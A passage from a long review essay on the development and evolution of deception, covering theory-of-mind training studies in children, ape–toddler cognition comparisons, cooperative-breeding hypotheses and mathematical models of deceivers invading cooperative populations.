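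When the children played the hiding game again, those who had learned about minds lied in about 6 of the 10 rounds, and the control group in fewer than 2, according to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, add that both groups lied more over six days of further tests, but the trained children still lied more often than the control group. The difference lasted for more than a month.

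The children had been honest in this game, but some had probably lied at home. In *The early deception survey (EDS)*, Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews (2026) report that 130 parents described 16 kinds of deception in children under four, the earliest at eight months. Parents' reports have the same weaknesses as Byrne and Whiten's field records. A toddler could also learn by reward to deny having done something, because a denial sometimes prevents a scolding. The hiding game is harder because the child has to supply false information.

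A child who gives false information may not intend to mislead. *Small-scale deceit* (Chandler, Fritz and Hala, 1989) describes a hide-and-seek board game played by 50 children, some only two and a half years old, and argues that children can deceive before the age of four. In 1991 Beate Sodian and her colleagues replied that younger children laid false trails both for a rival and for a partner trying to help them. A child who understood what false trails do would lay them only for the rival.

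### Ability and inclination

To deceive, a child must be both able and inclined to. In the 2015 trial, children could win each candy and the sticker only by misleading the experimenter. The trial therefore shows that learning about minds makes three-year-olds deceive more often when they already have a strong reason to, but not that it makes them want to deceive. If the experimenter had shared the candy whenever she found it, the same training might not have led to any lies.

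The trial also leaves open why the children told the truth at first. Lombrozo describes them as "unable or unwilling" to lie.

In 1992 Sodian and Uta Frith designed an experiment to distinguish the desire to beat a rival from the ability to deceive him. They gave autistic children two ways to stop a thieving puppet from taking a sweet out of a box. Sometimes the child could lock the box, and at other times the child could only tell the thief that it was locked. Locking the box works whatever the thief believes, but the lie works only if he believes it. The autistic children were good at locking the box but seldom lied, though they had the same reason to do both.

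This suggests that the children had trouble with the thief's beliefs, but they may also have had trouble saying something they knew to be untrue. In 1993 Claire Hughes and James Russell gave autistic children a task in which they could win a sweet by pointing to an empty box instead of the box that held the sweet. Many kept pointing to the sweet, even when there was no opponent to deceive. Boysen's chimpanzees had the same difficulty when they had to point to the smaller pile of sweets.

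Autistic people differ widely in how well they deceive. The review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* includes a study in which autistic children and adolescents became better at a deception game after training on false beliefs. In another study, 6 of 14 autistic adolescents and adults passed a deception test, but only two of the six could say where their opponent would then look. The other four may have been following a rule that worked (level 1), or may have understood the trick without being able to explain it.

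### What the training may have taught

The children in the 2015 trial could also have followed such a rule. The experimenter always believed them, so pointing to the empty cup won every time. A child could have learned this by trial and error, as Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees may have.

Many children do learn to deceive without training. In another study, children played a similar game over ten days, starting around their third birthday. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that most lost every round at first, began to deceive within the next few sessions, and then did it consistently. Some succeeded on the first day, and others were still losing on the tenth. Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better* reports that the fastest learners had better theory of mind and better executive function, which includes self-control.

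Theory of mind therefore seems to help children find the trick sooner. Lombrozo takes the 2015 trial as support for a stronger claim, that a basic theory of mind is a prerequisite for verbal deception, but the trial shows only that training increased lying. To show that theory of mind is necessary, researchers would have to show that children without it never lie to mislead, and some control children did lie in the game.

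The training may also have taught a narrower skill, which is giving an answer that does not match what is really there. Children practise this when they say that someone else will expect pencils in the box, and they need it to point to the empty cup. Lessons about quantities offer much less of this practice. The researchers argued that the children had not just memorised their lessons, because they used them to solve a new problem and were still doing so a month later. That counts against memorisation, but practice at giving untrue answers could carry over in the same way. Training a third group on a game that requires wrong answers but involves no one's beliefs, such as saying "night" when shown a picture of the sun, would test this. If these children went on to lie as often as the ones trained about minds, self-control would be the better explanation.

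### Small correlations and the direction of cause

Outside the training trials, the link between theory of mind and lying is weak. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23. Sai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 in another meta-analysis published that year. Theory of mind therefore accounts for about 5% and 3% of the variation in lying, respectively.

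Suppose that half of a group of children pass a false-belief test, and that 40% of those who pass tell a lie, compared with 20% of those who fail. The correlation between passing and lying would be about 0.22. Children who passed would be twice as likely to lie as those who failed, but most of them would still tell the truth.

The trial's larger difference is unsurprising, because all its children started out telling the truth and had the same strong incentive to lie. The meta-analyses include many older children, nearly all of whom understand false beliefs, so differences in how much they lie must have other causes. Theory of mind may also matter more after the first lie. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024) note in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* that theory of mind correlates much more strongly with keeping up a lie than with telling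 one, perhaps because the liar has to keep track of what the listener knows.

Lying could also improve theory of mind. University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits* describes a 2018 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which children taught to deceive did better than a control group on tests of theory of mind and executive function. But Wang and colleagues point out that the final tests took place the day after the four-day training ended. The improvement may have been a brief effect of practice.

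Wang and colleagues tested 104 children three times, four months apart, beginning at an average age of four and a half. Children who did better on false-belief tests tended to lie more in the hiding game four months later, even after the researchers controlled for age, language, self-control and family background. Earlier lying did not predict later performance on false-belief tests, but by the second round the children averaged 3.4 out of 4 on those tests, which left little room for lying to improve their scores. Two earlier longitudinal studies had different results. One found no link between theory of mind and lying over two years. In the other, understanding that people can want different things predicted later lying, but understanding false beliefs did not.

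A direct replication of the 2015 trial with more children would therefore be valuable, but none seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent training study, *Theory-of-mind training improves children’s resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026), is about how children respond to other people's deception.

### Children who can lie but don't

In *The Permission Paradox* (2026), Tan, Ding and Heyman tested whether moral concerns discourage children from lying in the hiding game. They told some of the 279 Singaporean children in the study, aged three to six, that giving a wrong answer is usually bad but that in this game they could say whatever they wanted to win. These children lied less than the others, although the researchers had expected permission to increase lying.

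*Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the effect was clear in the first and third experiments but appeared in the second only in an unplanned analysis. The researchers suggest that mentioning that wrong answers are bad made the children think about morality, or that the children suspected a test of their honesty. Hedrih also suggests that children who heard that lying was allowed may have thought the experimenter would expect a lie, so the truth would fool her. If so, they should have gone back to lying after a few rounds, since she believed them every time.

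A child who tells the truth in this game may still know how to lie. This is less of a problem for the 2015 trial because permission did not appear to affect the three-year-olds in the first experiment. Their honesty may have been due more to a lack of ability, though this finding too came from an unplanned analysis.

Gao and colleagues studied children who were much more likely to have the ability already. They gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper. The woman who gave it said that she had chosen it personally, and then asked the child whether they liked it. The researchers kept 66 children who had said they did not, and randomly assigned them to four weekly classes. One group discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes, and the control group discussed stories about physical events. The table gives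 the average scores:

| | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of mind, trained group (out of 8) | 3.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Theory of mind, control group (out of 8) | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Kind lies, trained group (out of 2) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Kind lies, control group (out of 2) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

A child scored one point for claiming to like the present and another for giving a plausible reason. Gao and colleagues conclude that theory of mind plays a causal role in polite lies, at least in the short term. But most children begin telling such lies at around four, so the nine-year-olds could probably already say "I like it" before the classes. The classes may instead have made them more inclined to lie by making them think more about how the woman would feel. That would also explain why the effect had gone six months later, since the children are unlikely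 to have forgotten how to tell a polite lie.

The classes may also have encouraged deception directly. In one story, a girl who wants a turn on a swing tells her friend that his mother needs him at home. The teacher asked what a character could do or say to change another character's mind. Each group had its own teacher and met as a single class, so some of the difference could be due to the teachers.

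Other experiences can change children's honesty without teaching them anything about beliefs. UC San Diego's *Lied to children more likely to cheat and lie* describes an experiment with 186 children aged three to seven, in which an adult first lied to about half of them. One lie is very unlikely to have taught these children anything new about minds, but it may have made lying seem more acceptable.

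A better theory of mind may make some people lie less. *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* describes research by Lavoie and colleagues in which young children who lied tended to have better theory of mind, but young adolescents with better theory of mind were more likely to tell only occasional, kinder lies, perhaps because they understood that people stop trusting a liar.

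## Cooperation as a rival explanation of human intelligence

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks human intelligence went so much further than that of other apes because humans cooperate in ways other apes seldom do. Long before children can tell a convincing lie, they point things out to adults, copy what adults show them, and try to bring back a partner who drops out of a game. Apes seldom do these things unless people have raised them. Chimpanzees do compete constantly, and are good at it, so if competition alone had produced human intelligence, it is hard to see why it did not do the same for them.

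### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The best-known evidence comes from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), which tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. Each ape and child did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days.

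Herrmann and colleagues proposed that children have special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and acquire much of their later intelligence by using those skills to absorb what their group knows. If so, children too young for school should beat apes on social tasks but not on physical ones. If humans instead simply have more general intelligence, children should beat apes on both.

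Ten of the tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a reward as its hiding place moved. The other six were social. In one, an experimenter showed how to get a treat out of a plastic tube. The children copied her, but the apes tried to bite the tube or break it open, according to Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. The table gives the percentage of correct responses:

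| Scale | What the tasks involved | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | Keeping track of a hidden reward | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | Choosing the larger amount | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | Finding food from noises or shapes, and using tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | Understanding and giving signals | 72 | 57 | 55 |
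| Theory of mind | Following gaze and recognising what someone was trying to do | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74% and the chimpanzees 36%.

The social gap depends heavily on social learning, which makes up a third of the social average but was tested in only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on causality also depends heavily on one of its four tasks. Children did better on the other three, but only 23% of them managed to reach a reward with a stick, compared with 74% of chimpanzees, and each individual had just one try. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, not only mental states.

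Guessing probably also made differences on the physical tasks look smaller, since subjects could succeed by guessing in 90% of those tasks but only a third of the social ones. If one animal knows the answer on 40% of trials and another on 60%, and both guess between two cups on the rest, they score 70% and 80%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 10. But guessing can't explain why chimpanzees did better than children on some of the physical tasks, because it can only shrink a difference.

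A more serious limitation is that none of the social tasks involved competition. The researchers chose skills that help young children take part in a culture, so they left out the food competitions in which chimpanzees seem to take account of what a rival can see. The results show that toddlers are better than apes at learning from others and working with them, but not that they are better at competing.

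Other researchers have since given the tests to many more species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests measured the intelligence that social competition is supposed to have favoured in apes, apes should do better than macaques. Either apes are less exceptional than most researchers think, or the tests miss much of what apes can do.

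### Human testers and human upbringing

De Waal objected that the toddlers were dealing with their own species and the apes with another. Whiten was also a critic, and co-wrote the letter *Comparing social skills of children and apes* with de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008).

Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it had made no significant difference whether apes dealt with a human or another ape. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects, and shyness was unrelated to scores on the social tasks. This suggests that the apes were not too nervous to do well. But an ape that is at ease with a person may still not understand why she is pointing at a cup.

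In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017), Leavens, Bard and Hopkins add that the apes faced the experimenter from inside a cage, and that they were between 3 and 21 years old while all the children were two. The children had also spent their lives among people who point, show and hand things over. In an earlier study by Tomasello's group, two apes raised by people followed pointing about as well as the children did, but the researchers had averaged these two apes' scores with those of apes that had not been raised this way.

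Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, tested the effect of upbringing directly. Apes raised in close communication with people did better than apes raised in ordinary captivity, especially on communication, and scored much like the two-year-olds in the 2007 study. There are very few such apes, but the result suggests upbringing accounts for a good part of the gap between apes and children.

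This does not mean that apes and children start out the same. In their own defence, Tomasello and Call (2008) cite human-raised apes as evidence that captivity with people, if it has any effect, improves apes' abilities. Wobber (2014) followed young apes as they grew and found that their development differed from children's more in social skills than in physical ones, so the difference does not come only from comparing toddlers with adult apes. Human upbringing may develop abilities in apes that growing up among other apes does not. That would fit the idea that culture builds human intelligence, but it would make the inherited difference smaller than the 2007 scores suggest.

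The children were not a broad sample of humanity either. Boesch, in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, points out that in some societies children pass false-belief tests much later than middle-class Western children do. Tomasello and Call answer that nobody has found such differences in the basic abilities of very young children.

### Joint goals

Tomasello once thought that humans have culture because they alone understand what others intend. By 2005, evidence that apes understand a good deal about others' goals and perceptions had convinced him that this could not be the whole explanation. In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that shared intentionality sets humans apart. This is the capacity to form joint goals and joint attention that each party is aware of. Two people running for the same bus don't have a joint goal in this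 sense, but two people carrying a table do, because each wants them to move it together and knows that the other does too.

In *Cooperation and human cognition*, Moll and Tomasello call their version the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that children's thinking develops through their dealings with other people. They accept that competition was the main force behind primate intelligence in general, but argue that cooperation produced the abilities only humans have, such as those needed to create institutions and systems of symbols.

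Some researchers say true cooperation requires partners to share a goal, take complementary roles, and be willing to help each other with those roles. In 2006 Felix Warneken and his colleagues tested for shared goals by having an adult stop halfway through a joint activity. Three young chimpanzees had worked well with the adult to get food out of an apparatus, though they ignored the purely social games. When the adult stopped, none tried to get him to continue. Every child of 18 or 24 months did so at least once, and some took him by the arm and pulled him back.

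Three chimpanzees are too few to represent a species, and they may have cared less about a human partner than they would have about another chimpanzee. In 2020 Raphaela Heesen and her colleagues interrupted bonobos that were grooming each other. The bonobos tended to resume with the same partner, and signalled more if they had caused the interruption. This is closer to what the children did, although a bonobo might go back only because that partner had just been willing to groom.

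Chimpanzees' group hunts raise the same difficulty. Christophe Boesch described chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast taking different roles as they hunted monkeys: one drove the prey, others blocked its escape, and another waited in ambush. Moll and Tomasello think that each chimpanzee just takes the best position still open. An observer on the ground would have trouble telling these two kinds of hunting apart. Researchers could look at whether a hunter helps another who has fallen out of position, even when this does not improve its own chance of a catch.

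Chimpanzees may also fail to cooperate because they cannot agree on how to divide the rewards. Bullinger (2011) describes experiments in which two chimpanzees had to pull in a tray of food together. Only pairs that could feed side by side succeeded, and even they tended to stop cooperating when the food was in one pile that the dominant partner could take. Bonobos are more tolerant than chimpanzees. In *Differences in the cognitive skills of bonobos and chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues found that bonobos did better at theory-of-mind tasks and chimpanzees did better with tools. A comparison of two species is weak evidence, but if fiercer competition always produced better theory of mind, chimpanzees should have done better at the theory-of-mind tasks.

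Joint attention also matters for teaching, because a pupil learns more easily if she realises that someone is showing her something for her benefit. Tomasello's group used to think that children copy a demonstrator's actions, whereas chimpanzees only try to get the same result in their own way. Tomasello (2018) writes that the group has had to soften this contrast because of later work, both its own and Whiten's.

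### Pointing and reaching

In an object-choice task, an experimenter hides food in one of several containers and then helps the subject by pointing to the right one or looking at it. Chimpanzees usually do poorly, even though they readily follow a person's gaze in other situations. Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, compared a helpful person who pointed to the food with a competitor who tried and failed to reach it. Both people stretched an arm towards the container, but the chimpanzees found the food only when the person was competing for it.

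Hare and Tomasello's result suggests that chimpanzees are better at understanding that someone wants food than that someone wants to tell them where it is. But reaching, unlike pointing, is not a signal, so the chimpanzees may have had trouble with communication in general, not just with helpful communication.

In *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, Herrmann and Tomasello (2006) therefore used a signal in both conditions. One experimenter, who had previously given the apes food, pointed to the correct container and said "Look here". Another, who had previously taken food away, held her palm out towards the correct container and told them not to take it. The 12 apes chose correctly 56% of the time when the experimenter was helping, which was no better than chance, and 69% when she was forbidding them. Children of 18 months showed the same pattern, but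 by 24 months they did better with the helpful gesture.

MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, found the opposite with 40 apes. The experimenter put out two pieces of banana and pointed to one, which the ape could have if he was being helpful; if he was competing, it could have only the other. The apes chose correctly 69% of the time with the helper and 42% with the competitor.

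The two results conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments the apes tended to go where the hand indicated, or at least did not avoid that place. This was always the right choice in 2006, but always the wrong one with the competitor in 2015. To do well with the competitor, an ape had to resist the banana that the experimenter had just drawn attention to, much as Boysen's chimpanzees had to resist the larger pile of sweets. MacLean and Hare's experiment therefore tested self-control as well as understanding.

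Their apes also found hidden food 73% of the time when the experimenter pointed helpfully with his hand about five centimetres from the container. They may only have been drawn to the spot nearest the hand. When he pointed at visible food with his hand in front of his chest, they did no better than chance. To isolate the effect of competition, an experimenter could make the same silent gesture towards the right container every time and vary only whether he had shared food with the ape or stolen it.

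The claim that apes do better in competition is plausible but less secure than it was in 2004. Townrow and Krupenye's bonobos, for example, kept track of what a partner had seen in a cooperative task.

### Help with raising children

An explanation of human intelligence based on cooperation must also explain why humans became cooperative. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued in her 2009 book *Mothers and Others* that shared child care was the cause. A chimpanzee mother usually raises her infant alone and waits five or six years before having another. Human mothers in foraging societies have children closer together, and can do so because grandmothers, fathers, older children and others help to feed and carry them. An infant that depends on several people has to attract their attention and judge who is willing to help, so infants who were better at reading others would have been more likely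 to survive.

Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik, working with Hrdy, looked for the same effect in marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys whose group members carry the infants and share food with them. In 2014 Burkart, van Schaik and their colleagues published tests of 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. Individuals could operate an apparatus that gave food to others but none to themselves. Of the factors tested, including brain size, the best predictor of how often members of a species did this was how much individuals other than the mother helped care for the young.

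This supports Hrdy's explanation of why people are so helpful, but does not directly support her explanation of why they are good at reading minds. Marmosets have small brains and, in the food contests described earlier, did not seem to understand that a barrier blocks a rival's view. Burkart and van Schaik argue that shared care made our ancestors more willing to share information and attention, and that this had such large effects because our ancestors already had the intelligence of apes. Their argument is reasonable but hard to test, since humans are the only living apes that raise their young this way. The other species that provide the most help are mainly marmosets and tamarins, which are closely related and so provide weaker evidence than independent cases would.

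In 2015 Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reviewed the evidence from birds and mammals and found no consistent sign that species with shared care are more intelligent than their relatives. Marmosets are at least sophisticated communicators. Researchers in Israel reported in 2024 that the monkeys use different calls to address different individuals, somewhat like names. These calls might help them coordinate infant care, but might also help them keep in touch in dense forest.

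### Whiten's deep social mind

Whiten himself came to think that Machiavellian intelligence was not enough to explain human intelligence. In 1999 he introduced the term "deep social mind" for the way people read one another's minds and let others read theirs. A chimpanzee may benefit from knowing a rival's intentions but has little reason to reveal its own, whereas people constantly reveal theirs by talking, pointing and showing what they are looking at. In later work with David Erdal, Whiten described a combination of cooperation, egalitarianism, mind-reading, language and culture that goes well beyond anything in other apes.

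The human eye is weaker evidence for this view than it once seemed. The white around the iris makes it easy to see where a person is looking, whereas the same part of a chimpanzee's eye is usually dark. Researchers took this to mean that chimpanzees had evolved to hide their gaze and humans to display it. In 2019, however, Juan Olvido Perea-García and his colleagues found that chimpanzees' pale irises stand out against their dark surroundings about as strongly as human irises do against white. In 2022, Fumihiro Kano and his colleagues showed that both humans and chimpanzees judge gaze direction more easily from eyes with white surrounds, especially when the image is small or shaded. White eyes do seem to help others follow a person's gaze, though dark eyes do not necessarily hide it.

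### Are cooperation and competition really rivals?

The cooperative and Machiavellian hypotheses hardly conflict as explanations of ape intelligence. Moll and Tomasello accept Humphrey's account of monkeys and apes, and Byrne and Whiten always counted alliances as part of Machiavellian intelligence. The disagreement is about what happened after the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

Apes have only some of the skills that competition would favour, although Tomasello's argument for a new cause assumes they already have them. In Kaminski's game with hidden food, six-year-olds could allow for a rival's false belief, but chimpanzees could not. Humans are therefore better than apes at outwitting rivals as well as at working with partners. Further competition could have produced this advantage, or people could have developed a better understanding of beliefs through cooperation and then used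 it against one another. Tests of living children and apes cannot show which of these happened.

The cooperative accounts also include competition. In Hrdy's account, infants compete for their carers' attention. Tomasello later argued that, starting around two million years ago, early humans came to depend on partners to get food, so diet is part of his explanation too. Anyone who needs a partner has to be chosen as one, which gives people a reason to be reliable but also to seem more reliable than they are. In Tomasello's account, competition between groups later extended cooperation from pairs of partners to whole societies.

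McNally and Jackson, who argue that cooperation favours deceivers, scored each primate species on whether its members form coalitions, share food and care for one another's young. These behaviours offer very different opportunities for cheating. Marmosets and tamarins share both food and child care, yet the 1988 catalogue contained no examples of deception by them. Few specialists had studied them, but they also live mostly in family groups, where a helper that shirks often harms its own relatives. Human foragers commonly live and work with people who are not close kin, so they have more to gain by taking meat without doing their share of the hunting.

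## Mathematical models of deception and the growth of intelligence

Researchers cannot rerun human evolution to find out whether competition or cooperation drove the growth of intelligence, but a mathematical model can at least show whether a proposed cause is strong enough to have done so. Because modellers have to write down every assumption, readers can also check how much of the result was assumed from the start.

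### Clever males and costly brains

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates groups of 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates, using strategies they invent or learn from one another. Genes control learning ability, which sets how quickly a male picks up a strategy that others already use, and brain capacity, which sets roughly how many strategies he can hold, up to 16, 32 or 64 depending on the simulation.

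Each strategy has a value between 0 and 1, and more valuable ones tend to be harder to learn. When two males compete, the probability that the first one wins is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × D))

where D is the total value of his strategies minus the total value of his rival's. Strategies that both males know cancel out. A male who knows four more average strategies than his rival has a lead of 2 and wins 73% of the time.

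Mating success rises much faster than success in contests. In Gavrilets and Vose's standard simulations, a male who wins 73% of his contests is about 3.5 times as likely to father any given infant as a male who wins half, and a male who wins all of them is ten times as likely. Large brains reduce survival by comparatively little. An infant with the highest possible learning ability and brain capacity has a 78% chance of surviving to adulthood, against 100% for an infant with neither.

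Everyone in the model starts with no learning ability and no capacity to store what they learn, and almost nothing changes for thousands of generations. Each trait is useless without the other, so a male with only one has a lower chance of surviving and gains nothing in return. Both traits can begin to increase only when one happens to drift upwards and lasts long enough for mutations to raise the other. This typically takes 5,000 to 25,000 generations, but it happens sooner in larger populations because they produce more mutations.

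A "cognitive explosion" follows. Males who can learn more strategies win more contests and have more sons who can do the same, and as more strategies circulate there is more to learn. Learning ability and capacity reach high values within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. In the saturation phase the traits stop rising, which Gavrilets and Vose attribute to the disadvantages of large brains. But in the simulations only learning ability settled at an intermediate level. Capacity rose nearly to the maximum the researchers had allowed, so that limit was part of the reason for the plateau.

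Gavrilets and Vose conclude that the process could produce considerable intelligence in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years a generation. They wanted to explain a burst of brain growth that lasted a couple of hundred thousand years, but the whole expansion took far longer. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* describes brains tripling in size over four million years, and Gavrilets's later paper, *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, describes several bursts with gradual growth in between. A single run of this process could account for at most one of those bursts.

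### What the model assumes

Gavrilets and Vose's model cannot show that cunning is useful, because they assumed that every strategy always helps the male who knows it. Nothing in the model makes a strategy deceptive, either. Each strategy is a pair of numbers that could represent a false alarm call, a way of making allies or a talent for singing. As *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out, any skill would work if it is hard to master, passes from one individual to another and leads to more offspring. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) built a rival model in which culture drives the growth of the brain. If both models can produce large brains, the success of one is not evidence against the other.

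The model therefore assumes that cunning is advantageous and tests whether the Machiavellian process could work, not whether it happened. Gavrilets and Vose accept this. They say they were not trying to explain why only the human lineage went through such an explosion, and they warn against applying the model directly to human history and society. They nonetheless suggest that intelligence may now decline, because social success no longer brings men so many more children. This effect looks weak in their own results, where cutting the advantage of the most successful males to a quarter lowered average capacity only from 57 strategies to 47.5.

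The strategies became simpler during the explosion, although complex ones were more useful, a result that was not built into the model. Simple strategies spread faster from male to male and took up the available brain capacity first. The males ended up with many easy tricks, which is closer to Byrne's picture of primates that learn tactics in very few trials than to a growing insight into other minds.

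In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) propose a way to determine what did happen, not just what could have. They suggest turning each hypothesis into a model that predicts the brain and body size of each extinct human relative, both at different ages and over evolutionary time. Researchers could then choose the model that best explains the data. The 2006 model can't be included in this comparison as it stands, because it measures brain capacity in number of strategies rather than in grams.

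### When deceivers can invade

Gavrilets and Vose assumed that cunning was beneficial, whereas McNally and Jackson investigated when deception would be. They used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation. Two individuals meet repeatedly, and each can give up an amount c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. Both do well if both help, but each would do even better by accepting help without giving any.

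McNally and Jackson modelled competition between three fixed strategies. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help in return. Honest defectors never help and do nothing to hide it. Tactical deceivers also never help, but they conceal this, for example by cheating only when nobody is looking, and the concealment reduces their payoff by d.

Conditional cooperators make mistakes, and help an honest defector in a proportion s of their encounters. Deception fools them with probability q. When it fails they may still help by mistake, so they help a deceiver with probability q + (1 − q)s, or q + s − qs. If C, T and H are the shares of conditional cooperators, tactical deceivers and honest defectors in the population, the average payoffs per round are:

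| Strategy | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperator | (b − c)C − c(q + s − qs)T − csH |
| Tactical deceiver | b(q + s − qs)C − d |
| Honest defector | bsC |

In a population of conditional cooperators, each earns b − c. A single deceiver earns b(q + s − qs) − d, and deception will spread if this is greater than b − c.

McNally and Jackson illustrate this with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, so that cooperators among themselves earn 1. If deception works 80% of the time, cooperators help a deceiver in 84% of encounters, which is worth 1.26 before subtracting the cost of deceiving, d. The deceiver can therefore invade if d is below 0.26. If deception works only half the time, the deceiver gets help in 60% of encounters, which is worth 0.9, so it would earn less than a cooperator even if deceiving cost nothing.

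Successful deceivers eliminate the cooperators they exploit. Suppose that q is 0.8 and d is 0.2. The deceivers spread until no cooperators are left, and then each deceiver has a payoff of −0.2 because it still spends effort hiding its cheating from other cheats. Honest defectors, which have a payoff of 0, then replace the deceivers, so deception disappears along with cooperation.

Deceivers can last only if deception works less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson assume the simplest form of this, q = 1 − T, so deceivers are almost never caught when they are rare and nearly always caught when they are common. This is reasonable for animals that learn, since babblers trust an alarm call less the more often it proves false. With d still at 0.2, the population settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. Both earn 0.56, while an honest defector would earn only 0.2. If d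 rises to 0.4, the deceivers' share falls to 9%.

The mixture persists only for some parameter values. If deceiving reduces a deceiver's payoff too little, cooperators cannot recover once they have become rare, because recovery requires d to be greater than cs. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the payoffs make the correct direction clear.) If deceivers become too common, honest defectors can invade and cooperation collapses as before.

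This result also helps answer an old objection to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. The objection, raised in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, is that it is unclear why an animal would stay in a close-knit group if its companions only exploit it. Cooperators in the mixed population lose nearly half of what they would earn without deceivers, but they still do far better than in a population where nobody helps.

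This model does not include any growth in intelligence. The deceivers follow a fixed strategy, and McNally and Jackson say that a deceiver need not have any beliefs about the effect of its acts. They also suggest that cooperation may have driven the evolution of complex mental abilities in humans by making deception advantageous. That would follow only if deceiving well requires such abilities, which is outside the scope of the model.

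### The test on primate species

If each form of cooperation gives deceivers something to exploit, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more. McNally and Jackson's comparison of 24 primate species was a test of this prediction. They gave a species one point for each of their three forms of cooperation (coalitions, food sharing and shared child care), added later reports to Byrne and Whiten's 1990 collection, and controlled for shared ancestry as well as for the number of papers. The table gives the estimated effects on the logarithm of the number of deceptions plus one, with standard errors:

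| | Wild animals only | Wild and captive animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each additional form of cooperation | 0.96 ± 0.34 | 0.72 ± 0.23 |
| Neocortex ratio | 0.83 ± 0.63 | −0.04 ± 0.43 |

Both effects of cooperation are statistically significant, but neither effect of the neocortex is. If the logarithms are natural, each additional form of cooperation is associated with about 2.6 times as many deceptions in the wild, after one is added to each count. The results were similar when McNally and Jackson used neocortex volume and when they left out the later reports.

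This evidence against Byrne and Corp's link between deception and the neocortex is weaker than it looks. The estimate for wild animals is positive but very uncertain, so the effect could be substantial. With only 24 species, it is also hard to separate the effects of two characteristics that may well be correlated.

McNally and Jackson call the comparison initial support rather than an authoritative test, partly because nearly all records of deception are anecdotes. Scoring each form of cooperation as present or absent treats a species that shares food once a year the same as one that shares it every day. Journals also seldom publish failures to find either cooperation or deception.

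Most of the recorded deceptions also don't fit the model. Kummer's baboon hid her grooming from a male who would have attacked her, and Fossey's gorilla hid her interest in a vine. Neither was pretending to be a good partner to get help. The juvenile baboon that screamed until a male came running fits better, because it exploited his readiness to defend youngsters. If the model explains the correlation, most of the extra deception in cooperative species should be of this kind. Sorting the existing records could test this. McNally and Jackson suggest watching animals during cooperative exchanges, and predict that deception will be most frequent where helpers give up the most.

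### Neural networks that learn whom to trust

An earlier model, in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), did let intelligence evolve. It simulated populations of 50 small neural networks that played repeated games against one another. Each network received its own payoff and its opponent's from the previous round, and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Mutations could add or remove neurons, some of which carried information over from earlier rounds. A network with none of these neurons could only cooperate every time or defect every time. Each neuron reduced its network's chance of reproducing, so extra neurons would spread only if their benefits outweighed this disadvantage.

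In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 6 points each and two defectors 2 each, while a defector who exploited a cooperator got 7 and left the cooperator with 1. In the other game, the snowdrift game, helping also benefits the helper, as when two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift and one digs. Helping alone is then better than nobody helping. The researchers ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations.

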